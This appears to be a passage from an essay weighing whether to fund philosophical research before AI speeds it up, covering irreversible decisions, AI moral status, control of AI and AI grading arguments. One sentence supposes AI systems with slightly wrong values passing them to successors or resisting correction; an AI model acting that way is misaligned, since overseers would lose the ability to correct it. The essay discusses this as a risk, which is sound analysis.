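Christiano used "subjective" to mean that he was measuring time by how much thinking gets done, not by the calendar. If AI systems did a century's worth of thinking and inventing in three years, his reassurance would cover only those three calendar years. Most of that thinking might also go into technology, leaving philosophy about where it was. Christiano allowed that AI might speed up technology and philosophy unequally, but believed Dai overestimated the difference.

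### Choices that are hard to undo

The disagreement depends largely on which early decisions people will be unable to reverse. Suppose a bad decision does one unit of damage a year, and extra research lowers the chance of making it by two percentage points. If people can correct the decision after three years, the research is worth 0.06 units. If the decision lasts a century, the research is worth 2 units, more than thirty times as much. A small improvement in philosophy could therefore be worth paying for when a decision is nearly permanent, but rarely otherwise.

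Many decisions about AI that look permanent can be reversed. Anthropic replaced the document that sets out its model's values less than three years after first publishing one. A company can correct a philosophical mistake in such a document by training the next model differently, as long as people control the training. Correcting mistakes gets harder if AI systems take over AI research, as Lifland and colleagues expect soon, because a system with slightly wrong values might pass them on to its successors or resist correction.

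Choosing what to aim for in AI training already means taking a philosophical position. Many approaches try to make AI act on human preferences. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that this is far from obviously right, since some humans are sadists. They also mention that if some AI systems matter morally for their own sake, they may have rights, and training them to share human aims could violate those rights. Discovering this later would not undo the harm. The opposite mistake could also be hard to reverse. If a country gave AI systems votes or property and then learned that they felt nothing, it might not be able to take those rights back.

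Decisions about who controls AI are probably the hardest to reverse. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai's main opponent hoped that powerful AI would be overseen by a few careful people, who could stop ordinary users from seriously harming others. Dai objected that this would give the overseers enormous power, which might corrupt them. Political philosophers have studied concentrated power for centuries, so they could contribute something without a new theory. But they would need to reach the people designing these arrangements, not just journal readers.

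Governments can often keep their options open without answering the underlying question. For example, a government that doesn't know whether AI systems are conscious can temporarily protect the systems most likely to be conscious and review that protection every two years. Finding such compromises is much easier than solving the mind-body problem. It could be a good use of limited time, although competition between countries or companies may put those who wait at a disadvantage.

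### If AI soon does most of the philosophy

Everything so far assumes people produce the ideas. Suppose instead that in 2032 AI systems start producing 100 units of good philosophy a year in a field where people used to produce one. The 2.4 extra units from doubling the human effort would then equal about nine days of AI work. If AI would have found the same results anyway, the doubling would only make them available a little sooner.

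Waiting would also be cheaper if AI cut the cost of philosophical work to a hundredth. The $13 million that now pays 100 philosophers for a year would then buy as much work as 10,000 philosophers do in a year. A funder who expects this should save her money, unless the results are needed before then.

But early human work becomes more valuable if it affects how well AI does philosophy. Suppose AI systems produce their 100 units a year for ten years, but there is only a 60 per cent chance that they have learned to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. If they haven't, their work is useless. Raising the chance to 61 per cent adds 10 units on average, about four times the 2.4 units from ordinary research. These numbers are invented, but they show why a funder might pay philosophers to grade arguments or design tests for AI rather than write more papers.

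Dai and his opponent disagree about whether this work can wait. The opponent argues that it can, because an obedient AI system should make it easier for people to work out what good philosophical reasoning is. Humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for AI to improve on them there than in technology. Dai replies that if people have made little progress on the question by the time such AI exists, it probably won't be able to help much. He also expects companies to spend far more on making AI good at technical work than at philosophy, because technical work is what customers pay for.

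The opponent is probably right that AI will help a lot with parts of the work, such as finding objections and working out what a view implies. But people will still need an independent way to check an AI system's judgment, because a system's approval of its own standards proves very little. Dai's point about customers also suggests where a small amount of outside money could matter most.

Work of this kind can also avoid part of the delay, because a company can use a good test for its models without waiting for philosophers to accept the theory behind it. Suppose the delay is one year instead of five. With a λ of 0.75, doubling the effort over three years would produce 35 per cent more usable work by the end of 2030, whereas the original example produced nothing by then. Raising the number of people on a single question from 20 to 120 over the same three years would produce about 83 per cent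 more, even with a λ of 0.5. But if AI systems are doing most of the research by the end of 2027, even this is too slow, and only people who already work on the problem can help.

A company that adopts a test early skips the years of objections that would normally expose the test's faults. If the graders share a bias, such as a liking for tidy theories, engineers could build that bias into every system they train with those grades, and those systems might then write most of the philosophy that people read.
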